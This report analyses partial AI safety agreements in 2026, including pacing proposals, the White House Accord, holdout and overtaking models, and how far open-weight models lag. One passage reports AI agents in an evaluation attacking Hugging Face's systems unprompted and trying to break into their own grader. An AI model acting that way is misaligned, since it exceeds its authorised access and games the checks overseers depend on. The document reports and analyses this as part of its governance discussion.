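# Non-signatory developers and the holdout problem in partial AI safety agreements

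## Which developers have agreed to restraint, and which have not

A partial AI safety agreement commits some, but not all, of the developers able to build advanced artificial intelligence to restraint. The companies or states that accept its limits are its signatories. Capable developers and states that have not accepted them, for whatever reason, are outsiders. Signatories bear the disadvantages of holding back, while outsiders can use the time to catch up or can benefit from the safety that the signatories' restraint provides. Negotiators of environmental treaties have long known this problem. A holdout is an outsider whose consent the others need or want and who withholds it, often to get better terms.

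In 2026, leaders of several American AI companies said publicly that development should slow down, and later the same month six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Other capable companies, in the United States and abroad, did not sign.

### Models, compute and the meaning of pacing

Frontier developers are the companies whose best AI models are among the most capable in the world. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026), an explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists four American companies at the top: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

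All of these developers depend on compute, the computing capacity used to train, study and run models. It comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Researchers need a lot of it for experiments before a large training run, and serving the finished model takes more with each customer. Because the chips are physical and expensive, governments can count them and block their export, which is hard to do with ideas.

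Many frontier developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have released many such models, as have Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia in the United States. A company that sells access can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but a company that has published the weights cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

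Other developers can copy some of a model's abilities even when its weights are private. In distillation, a developer gives a stronger model many questions or tasks, collects the outputs, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This usually costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch, but it requires a stronger model to copy. An outsider's progress therefore depends partly on how fast the leading developers advance and how freely they sell access to their models.

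A pause temporarily stops the growth of AI capability. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but the labs carried on. Pacing means slowing the growth of capability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described it more specifically in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In his description, companies keep training models but take enough time to align them (make their behaviour match what people intend) and to build safeguards, while outside evaluators confirm that the work is done.

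Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Martin prefers pacing for a different reason. People in the industry tend to believe that someone will eventually build any technology that is possible, and on that view an indefinite pause is not practical.

Whether signatories pause or only pace their development also matters for developers outside the agreement. During a pause, an outsider gains on the signatories by as much as it progresses. Under pacing, the signatories keep progressing too, so an outsider gains only if it progresses faster than their agreed pace.

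### The employee statement and Amodei's plan

The year's first collective call came in July, when employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that had 1,171 signatures by 29 July. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and Amodei. The statement says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

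*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. It left the decision to use those tools for later, and signing it did not commit any employer to anything. It gave the reason that competition put each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an attached comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the labs should start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

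Two developments over the summer persuaded Amodei to go further. First, AI progress accelerated sharply, which he attributed mainly to recursive self-improvement, AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI. Second, during an evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets. They also tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Amodei considered the damage small but the pattern alarming. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

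His essay appeared over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It contains a plan in three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess how models are trained as well as how the finished ones behave. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for others.
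2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult, Amodei notes, and need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

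According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most feasible global agreement would be a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought a deal to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. But he argued that a country gives up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent.

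Each step of the plan treats outsiders differently. A company can accept embedded evaluators without anyone else's agreement. Coordination among democracies would produce a partial agreement that leaves out the Chinese labs, and global coordination would try to bring them in. Amodei hoped that slowing down might give safety work "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and he wanted to do this without giving up the American lead. How long the democracies could slow down on their own would then depend on the size of that lead.

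Leaders at rival companies OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within twenty-four hours, according to Martin. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that his company would adopt them too. ABC News also reported him as saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Musk joined the calls for a slowdown. Google's position is less clear from these accounts, but one of its researchers, Stephanie Chan, had already written in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was among those who publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

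Agreeing that everyone should slow down is not the same as committing to do it. Martin describes the companies as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which both would do better by holding back together, but each has reason to press on whatever the other does. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not exploit it. Embedded evaluators are meant to provide that assurance by placing an independent team inside each company, so that its rival does not have to take its word.

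### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. The document covers less than its name suggests. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the accord to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before.

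*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, now part of his company SpaceX. Nvidia differs somewhat from the others because its main business is selling the chips on which they train their models.

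Each company undertook to put in place four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out at length:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to models breaking into systems they should not touch;
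- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements for now. Trump called it "morally binding", but Rugaber and colleagues observe that it came with no penalties and that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to.

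The Accord does not limit the pace of development. Its commitments concern how a company oversees its models, and a company could meet all of them while training new models as fast as its compute allows. An audit might delay a particular release, since the company has to fix any faults found, but this is much weaker than the limits on the rate of progress that Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier. The president had ruled out such limits that same day, promising never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Amodei signed but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words.

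OpenAI has shown some restraint without any agreement. Rugaber and colleagues report that the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and that Altman said on television that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI made these decisions on its own and can reverse them at any time.

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he described the Accord as an industry-wide move in the same direction. The essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit the models to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also cap the speed of AI-driven AI research, so that recursive self-improvement never runs entirely by itself, and would pace the frontier as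 a whole. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. For the same reason, he wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. At the end of the month, OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

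In December, the six companies in the Accord agreed to form internal monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee review by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

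### The developers outside

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch at which the other executives agreed the Accord, but neither company signed it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both companies develop their own models. They also rent out compute on a very large scale, including to other AI developers, so their absence matters for any later agreement that controls who may use compute and how much.

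Smaller American developers have not signed either, including Thinking Machines, although its chief scientist signed the employee statement in July. All six signatories are American, so every developer based abroad is also outside the agreement. These include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China and Mistral in France, all of which publish the weights of many of their models. A slowdown among today's leaders might also tempt investors to found new companies outside the agreement.

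Governments have so far done little to narrow the gap between the American signatories and the Chinese labs. In late September the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump saw no reason to do more while America was ahead. He described AI as a race with no second place and asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" in remarks quoted by Rugaber and colleagues.

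No agreement yet limits the pace of development, so every company is still an outsider on that issue. The six signatories of the Accord are the most likely founding members of an agreement that did set a limit. Evaluators and auditors can reduce the distrust among them, but inspecting Anthropic or OpenAI will not slow down a laboratory in Hangzhou or a start-up that has signed nothing. If the signatories trusted each other completely, would the developers outside the agreement still stop them from agreeing to slow down?

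## Cheaters, free riders, holdouts and overtaking

If the signatories of a partial agreement trusted one another completely, none would worry that another was secretly breaking the rules. But three other problems come from developers that never joined, and trust among the signatories would not solve them.

### Four problems with different cures

Suppose that two AI companies, A and B, agree not to train any model above a certain size for a year.

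A cheater is a signatory that secretly breaks the limits it accepted. A would be cheating if it trained a larger model in a data centre it had not declared. To prevent this, B needs a way to find out and a response that makes cheating unprofitable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a simple condition for two rivals to stay honest. If a working agreement is worth 1 to each of them, cheating does not pay as long as

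*U* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

Here *U* is the value of winning the race that would follow, *d* is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first to cheat wins it. With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, a cheater would need a better than 74% chance of winning. Verification lowers *p*, because if B discovers the cheating quickly, it starts racing too, and A's chance stays near 50%. In an illustrative example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter it, provided that the other side really would restart its own development.

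A free rider is an outsider that benefits from other developers' safety efforts without contributing. Suppose company C is three years behind A and B. It reads the safety research they publish, benefits from the lower risk of disaster, and spends its whole budget on new products. C may never threaten anyone's lead, and A and B may still be better off with their agreement than without it. But they carry the whole burden, and other companies may ask why they should sign. The remedy is to penalize staying out or to keep some of the benefits for members. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) notes that in some models the temptation to free-ride grows with the number of players, because each bears only its share of the harm it does. That fits pollution better than a catastrophe that would destroy every developer, because each would then bear the full loss.

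A holdout withholds consent that the others need or want. Suppose A and B want every owner of large data centres to report unusually large training jobs. C owns a third of those centres and will sign only if the others pay for its audits. A and B can improve the offer or redesign the agreement to work without C.

Overtaking happens when an outsider catches up with or passes the signatories because they slowed down. For example, C might be six months behind A and B and keep working at its usual speed while they pause for a year. This can happen even if C wants nothing from them and has no interest in their safety research. To avoid being overtaken, A and B can shorten the pause so that their lead outlasts it, slow C down, or bring C into the agreement.

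One company can pose several of these problems at once. A Chinese lab might use a pause to catch up, benefit from the safety research done meanwhile, and demand access to American chips in exchange for signing. Solving one problem can also make another worse. Offering chips might persuade a holdout to sign, but the chips would make it better equipped to overtake the remaining signatories if it later left the agreement.

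Verification addresses only cheating. If C openly trains a model that A and B have agreed not to train, an inspector could only confirm what C has already announced. Inspections would matter again if C signed, because its promise would need checking too. A and B could also use good information about C's progress to judge how long they could safely wait, but that information would not slow C down.

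### Two labs that trust each other and one that stays out

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with a January 2026 exchange in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis if he would support a pause if all his rivals paused too. He said he thought he would. A single holdout would break that condition, even if all the other developers cooperated.

This example uses invented numbers to show what the outsider, C, changes. A and B trust each other perfectly and decide together whether to race or hold back, while C races whatever they do.

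- If A and B race, they stay ahead of C, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%.
- If they hold back and C stays behind, the risk is 10%.
- If they hold back and C overtakes them, the risk is 25%, because the new leader is less careful.

Survival is worth 100 to A and B if they lead and *v* if C leads. A catastrophe is worth nothing to anyone. Racing is therefore worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. If *q* is the chance that C overtakes, restraint is worth 90 × (1 − *q*) + 0.75 × *v* × *q*. It beats racing when

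*q* < 10 / (90 − 0.75*v*)

If *v* is 40, meaning A and B would much rather lead than follow, restraint is worthwhile only if the chance of overtaking is below one in six. If *v* is 100, meaning they care only about safety, it is worthwhile for chances up to two in three.

| Value to A and B of surviving under C's lead (*v*) | Restraint pays if the chance of overtaking is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
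| 20 | 13% |
| 40 | 17% |
| 70 | 27% |
| 90 | 44% |
| 100 | 67% |

This calculation already assumes that A and B trust each other as much as possible, so it is C that deters them, mostly because C might win. With *v* at 40, A and B lose 60 points if they are overtaken, falling from 90 to 30. The extra danger of catastrophe accounts for 15 of those points and the loss of the lead for the other 45.

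When the chance of overtaking is between one in six and two in three, A and B refuse a policy that would make everyone safer. At a 40% chance, for example, restraint lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 20% to 16%, but with *v* at 40 it is worth only 66 to A and B, against 80 for racing. A member of the public who did not mind which company led would want them to hold back. Fear of outsiders can therefore stop an agreement even when the overall risk, including the risk from outsiders, would be lower than in a race.

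Different parties may also assign different values to *v*. If C is a new American company, the shareholders of A and B may dread its success while the American government hardly minds. The prospect of being overtaken would then deter the companies from restraint, but the government would still be willing to require it. If C is Chinese, the American government may fear its success more than the shareholders do.

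The example understates the case for restraint in one respect, because it assumes that A and B are certain to stay ahead if they race. Suppose instead that C had a 10% chance of passing them even in a race. With *v* at 40, racing would be worth about 75, and restraint would be better than racing if it left C with less than about a 25% chance of overtaking. Only the increase in the chance of losing the lead counts against restraint, because A and B already face some of that risk when they race.

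### The argument from outsiders

The claim that outsiders make restraint pointless is an argument with four premises:

1. Some capable developers will stay out of any agreement.
2. They will catch up while it lasts.
3. Being caught leaves the signatories worse off than racing would have done.
4. The signatories can neither bring the outsiders in nor hold them back.

If all four are true, the signatories do better to race, even if they trust each other completely. The argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, outsiders are no reason to refuse a one-year pause if they need ten years to catch up, or if they would sign in return for a payment the signatories can afford.

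In the three-lab example, premise 1 puts C outside the agreement, premise 2 makes *q* large, and premise 4 means that A and B cannot change either. Premise 3 requires being overtaken to be worse than racing, which is also bad. It is easy to mistake this for the weaker claim that being overtaken is bad. Whether premise 3 holds depends on *v* and on the risks of catastrophe.

When overtaking is certain, premise 3 is hard to deny. With the example's numbers, A and B then prefer to race even if *v* is 100, because a careless leader brings a 25% risk and the race only 20%. If C became as careful as A and B once it led, reducing the risk to 10%, they would still prefer to race unless they valued survival under its lead at 89 or more. But usually nobody knows beforehand whether an outsider will catch up, and then the choice depends heavily on how bad its lead would be.

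### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than a race

The best-known case for premise 3 is about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, so that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage that the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes in order to dispute his view. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first rests on a similar fear. After an open letter in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba's plans to invest over 53 billion dollars, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed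 to an AI Race?*

A serious argument against restraint is that a race might end in catastrophe but might also end well, whereas domination by an authoritarian government with superintelligent AI might be permanent. Someone who thinks such domination is almost as bad as extinction will put *v* near zero, and will accept restraint only if the chance of overtaking is below about 11%.

But people who make this argument mostly assert how bad a Chinese lead would be. The formal literature does little better, since the values below for losing the race are all low and all assumed. Aarne and Petrie set it at zero, the same as a catastrophe, "for simplicity", but concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. In Gan's main example, survival without strategic control is worth a fifth of survival with it, which corresponds to a *v* of 20, but Gan says that no evidence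 guides the choice. Roussel and colleagues try values equivalent to 0 and 30.

Correcting such an assumption makes cheating somewhat more tempting, as Aarne and Petrie point out, because if losing is less terrible than catastrophe, a cheater has less to fear from a race it might lose. But the correction also makes restraint more attractive when there is an outsider like C, because A and B risk losing to C by holding back, and that loss would be less terrible than they had assumed.

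The case also depends on China using its lead against others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a problem of hidden intentions, in which one state gains a decisive advantage and a second state cannot tell whether the first wants to violate its sovereignty. The value *v* is then an average over the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. If life under a restrained leader were worth 90 and life under a predatory one 10, someone who thought the two equally likely would put *v* at 50. Anyone arguing for a *v* near zero has to show that a predatory leader is much more likely, which takes evidence about how the Chinese government would behave as well as how powerful the technology would be.

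A follower that catches up with the leader does not necessarily win. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stands still for three years and the follower passes it. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower had relied largely on the leader's ideas and slows down once it is in front. In that simulation, temporarily losing the lead matters only if the follower can do something decisive with a brief advantage. A quick cyberattack or a military coup might be decisive, but a few months of better products would not be.

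*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) goes further and argues that racing is in nobody's interest, because international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the same benefits with much less risk. This is a good reason to seek a wider agreement, but it does not settle premise 3, which compares racing with holding back while China carries on. If cooperation with China is available, premise 4 is the one that fails.

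### What formal models assume about a racing rival

Premise 3 also depends on whether restraint makes anyone safer while someone else is still racing. The answer differs between recent models because they are built on different assumptions about where the danger comes from.

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, is the least favourable to restraint. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Progress at the frontier, which is set by the more advanced firm, may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops while its rival continues therefore loses business without reducing the danger. With the paper's illustrative settings, stopping is worth 0.74 years of current profit to a firm whose rival never stops, while racing on is worth 1.18 years. If both firms stop together, the figure is 10 years.

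Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If the suspicion is very strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. (An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own.) But at a moderate speed of detection, their formulas allow both firms to stop as long as each sees at least a 9% chance that the other is willing, because stopping together is so beneficial. If an outsider has openly refused to stop, that chance is zero. Premise 3 is then true, and it follows directly from the assumption that stopping alone makes nobody safer.

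The same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, drop that assumption in a second model, presented in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In this model, safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only when the most advanced firm is ahead of what safety knowledge can handle. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and cares only about its own profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

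The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which the model sums up in a single number, the effective hazard:

- below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not;
- between that level and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1 when α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Faster safety progress lowers both cut-offs, so firms become willing to pace at lower levels of danger.

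These results bear on premise 3. Above the upper cut-off, a leader gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that always races, because the safe interval is worth more than the lead it loses. In the middle range, the leader loses by pacing against such a rival, but perhaps not by much. In one example it gets 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once, a difference of about 1.5%.

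The argument from outsiders also holds only if C keeps racing once it is in front, and a profit-seeking company that believed in the danger might slow down instead. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level, and then both firms keep to the safe speed because a disaster would ruin the follower too.

If firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can cheat by hiding new AI models until release, pacing becomes harder to sustain when the danger is moderate, and it breaks down if the AI models stay hidden too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could reveal them sooner. That would help between A and B, but C has admitted no evaluators. In the model, safety knowledge also grows at the same rate whatever the firms do, so the model cannot show whether a pause speeds up safety research, or who pays for it.

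Roussel and colleagues model states instead of firms. A leader and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but winning this way carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth less, and in a catastrophe both sides lose *K*, which can be larger than 1. Depending on the numbers, both states pause, both race, or either outcome is possible and which one occurs depends on trust. In a fourth case, labelled "Subversion" in the paper, the leader pauses even though the laggard races.

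Subversion is the test case with A and B as the leader and C as the laggard, and the paper's formulas show when it can arise. Suppose that the winner takes everything and that the more capable state usually wins. If *L* is the chance that the leader would lose when both states make the same choice, it pauses against a racing rival when

*K* > 19.7*L* − 1

For two equally capable states, *L* is one half, so a pause is justified only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival were pausing too, 1.6 times would be enough. An outsider that races on therefore makes a pause much harder to justify between equals. But a leader with a 12% chance of losing pauses once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, and a leader with a chance below 5% pauses in any case. Premise 3 is therefore false for a leader that far ahead.

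Roussel and colleagues base their 15% estimate on surveys of AI researchers. In their model, states choose only once, and the race ends when one of them wins. They acknowledge that in reality governments could change course as the lead narrowed, and that the loser might go on to build its own dangerous system.

In Gan's month-by-month simulation of a race, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on when the leader slows down. The leader starts six months ahead of a follower that never slows down. If both race, the risk is 80%. If the leader pauses for the first twelve months, the longest it can wait before the follower catches up, and moves its research compute into safety work, the risk falls to 29%. But a rule that slows the leader whenever the monthly danger reaches a ceiling raises the risk to 97%. The ceiling takes effect late, when the models are already powerful, and the follower nearly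 catches up and has a dangerous system too.

These percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. They assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final milestone, perhaps because it can then stop the other. If the follower continues to the end anyway, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Pausing is therefore of little use to Gan's leader unless the leader can eventually stop the follower.

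The fact that developers race is weak evidence for premise 3, because racing can be the best reply to a racing rival and still be a disaster for everyone taking part. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) describes conditions under which rivals race even though the expected result, allowing for the risk, is a loss. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) explains why. A catastrophe would hit the leader and the follower equally, so it does not affect how each compares leading with following, and only the prize for being first matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies, which race towards an achievement with negative expected value once the market passes a critical size.

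Most of these models have only two players. That suits the test case, because two labs that trust each other perfectly can act as one player, but it suits the actual industry less well because there are several possible outsiders. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more companies increases speed and risk. The three-lab example shows one reason. With *v* at 40, A and B can tolerate an outsider that has a 5% chance of overtaking them. If there were four such outsiders with independent chances, the chance that at least one overtook them would be about 19%, and A and B would race.

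## How fast outsiders would catch up

The second premise of the argument from outsiders is that they will catch up while an agreement lasts. Whether they would depends on the size of the signatories' lead and on how fast an outsider would advance once the companies it learns from had slowed down. Several groups have measured the lead, but the outsider's speed during a slowdown is harder to know because the leading developers have not yet slowed down together.

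### Three months or nine

Analysts usually measure the gap by taking an outsider's score on a set of tests and finding when a leading developer first released a model that scored as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

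How far outsiders lag depends partly on when the lag is measured. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, but it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes better weights. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71.

The research group Epoch AI has its own index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do). In May 2026 the group found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed ones by an average of four months since January. Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the open-weight lag at six to seven months as of October 2026, when the strongest open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

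Government evaluators have also concentrated on hacking, because the gap between frontier and open-weight models is the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download the same abilities. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

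Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no gap in months, but the model was well behind:

- It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 had scored 24%.
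- It never gained the power to run any code it liked on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models managed this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
- In the simulated company network it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

Kimi K3.1 Pro then closed much of this gap. Moonshot released it in October 2026, four months after the closed model Claude Mythos 5, and published the weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

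Much of the disagreement between these figures comes from the choice of tests. Late in October the company Artificial Analysis revised its main index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American large models pulled ahead again?"), points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so a follower may look closer to the leaders than it is.

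Sudden jumps at the frontier also affect how long catching up takes. AISI's July comparison matched GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. The assessment of Kimi K3 compared it with the strongest models available in July. A lag measures only how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level, so a follower that is four months behind by this measure can still need much longer to match the next jump.

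The private tests and the long tasks are the better guide to overtaking, because they are closer to the work of building the next model. They suggest a lead of six months or more. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Three months is a reasonable pessimistic figure, though even that could understate the lead, because Raschka counts only publicly available models and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

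### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose that the signatories are *L* months ahead, counted in months of progress at their normal speed. They slow to a fraction *s* of that speed, while an outsider advances at *r* times it. After *t* months the lead is *L* + *st* − *rt*, which means that it is gone after

*t* = *L* / (*r* − *s*)

If the signatories work at half speed (*s* = 0.5) and the outsider works at the signatories' old pace (*r* = 1), a six-month lead lasts 12 months and a three-month lead lasts six. If the signatories pause completely instead, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* months. If the outsider works no faster than the signatories (*r* ≤ *s*), it never catches up.

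This treats the outsider as independent of the signatories. Suppose instead that a share *m* of its progress comes from copying them, and that this share slows down when they do. The outsider's speed becomes

*r*(1 − *m* + *ms*)

When *m* is 0.5, the outsider's own work still contributes 0.5 of its old pace, but copying contributes 0.25 instead of 0.5. The outsider now moves at 0.75 of the old pace and the signatories at 0.5. It gains a quarter of a month on them each month, so the time to catch up doubles to 24 months for a six-month lead and 12 months for a three-month lead.

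When *r* is 1, the catch-up time is *L* divided by (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*). However much the signatories slow down, an outsider that copies half its progress therefore takes twice as long to catch up as one that copies nothing, and one that copies three-quarters takes four times as long.

| Lead and signatories' speed | Months until the lead is gone: no copying | Half copied | Three-quarters copied |
|---|---|---|---|
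| 3 months, half speed | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 6 months, half speed | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 3 months, 80% of normal speed | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 6 months, 80% of normal speed | 30 | 60 | 120 |

The formula leaves out one factor that shortens the signatories' lead. On the day they slow down, an outsider six months behind still has six months' worth of their released models to copy. Suppose these models let it continue at full speed until it reaches the level the signatories had on that day. If the signatories slow to half speed and *m* is 0.5, a six-month lead then lasts 18 months instead of 24, and a three-month lead lasts nine instead of 12. In a complete pause, the outsider's reliance on copying would give the signatories no extra time, because the models it needed to catch up would already have been released.

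Signatories could also restrict access to their models. If this ended the copying completely and the outsider found no substitute, the outsider's speed in this example would fall to one half, the same as the signatories' speed, so their lead would never shrink.

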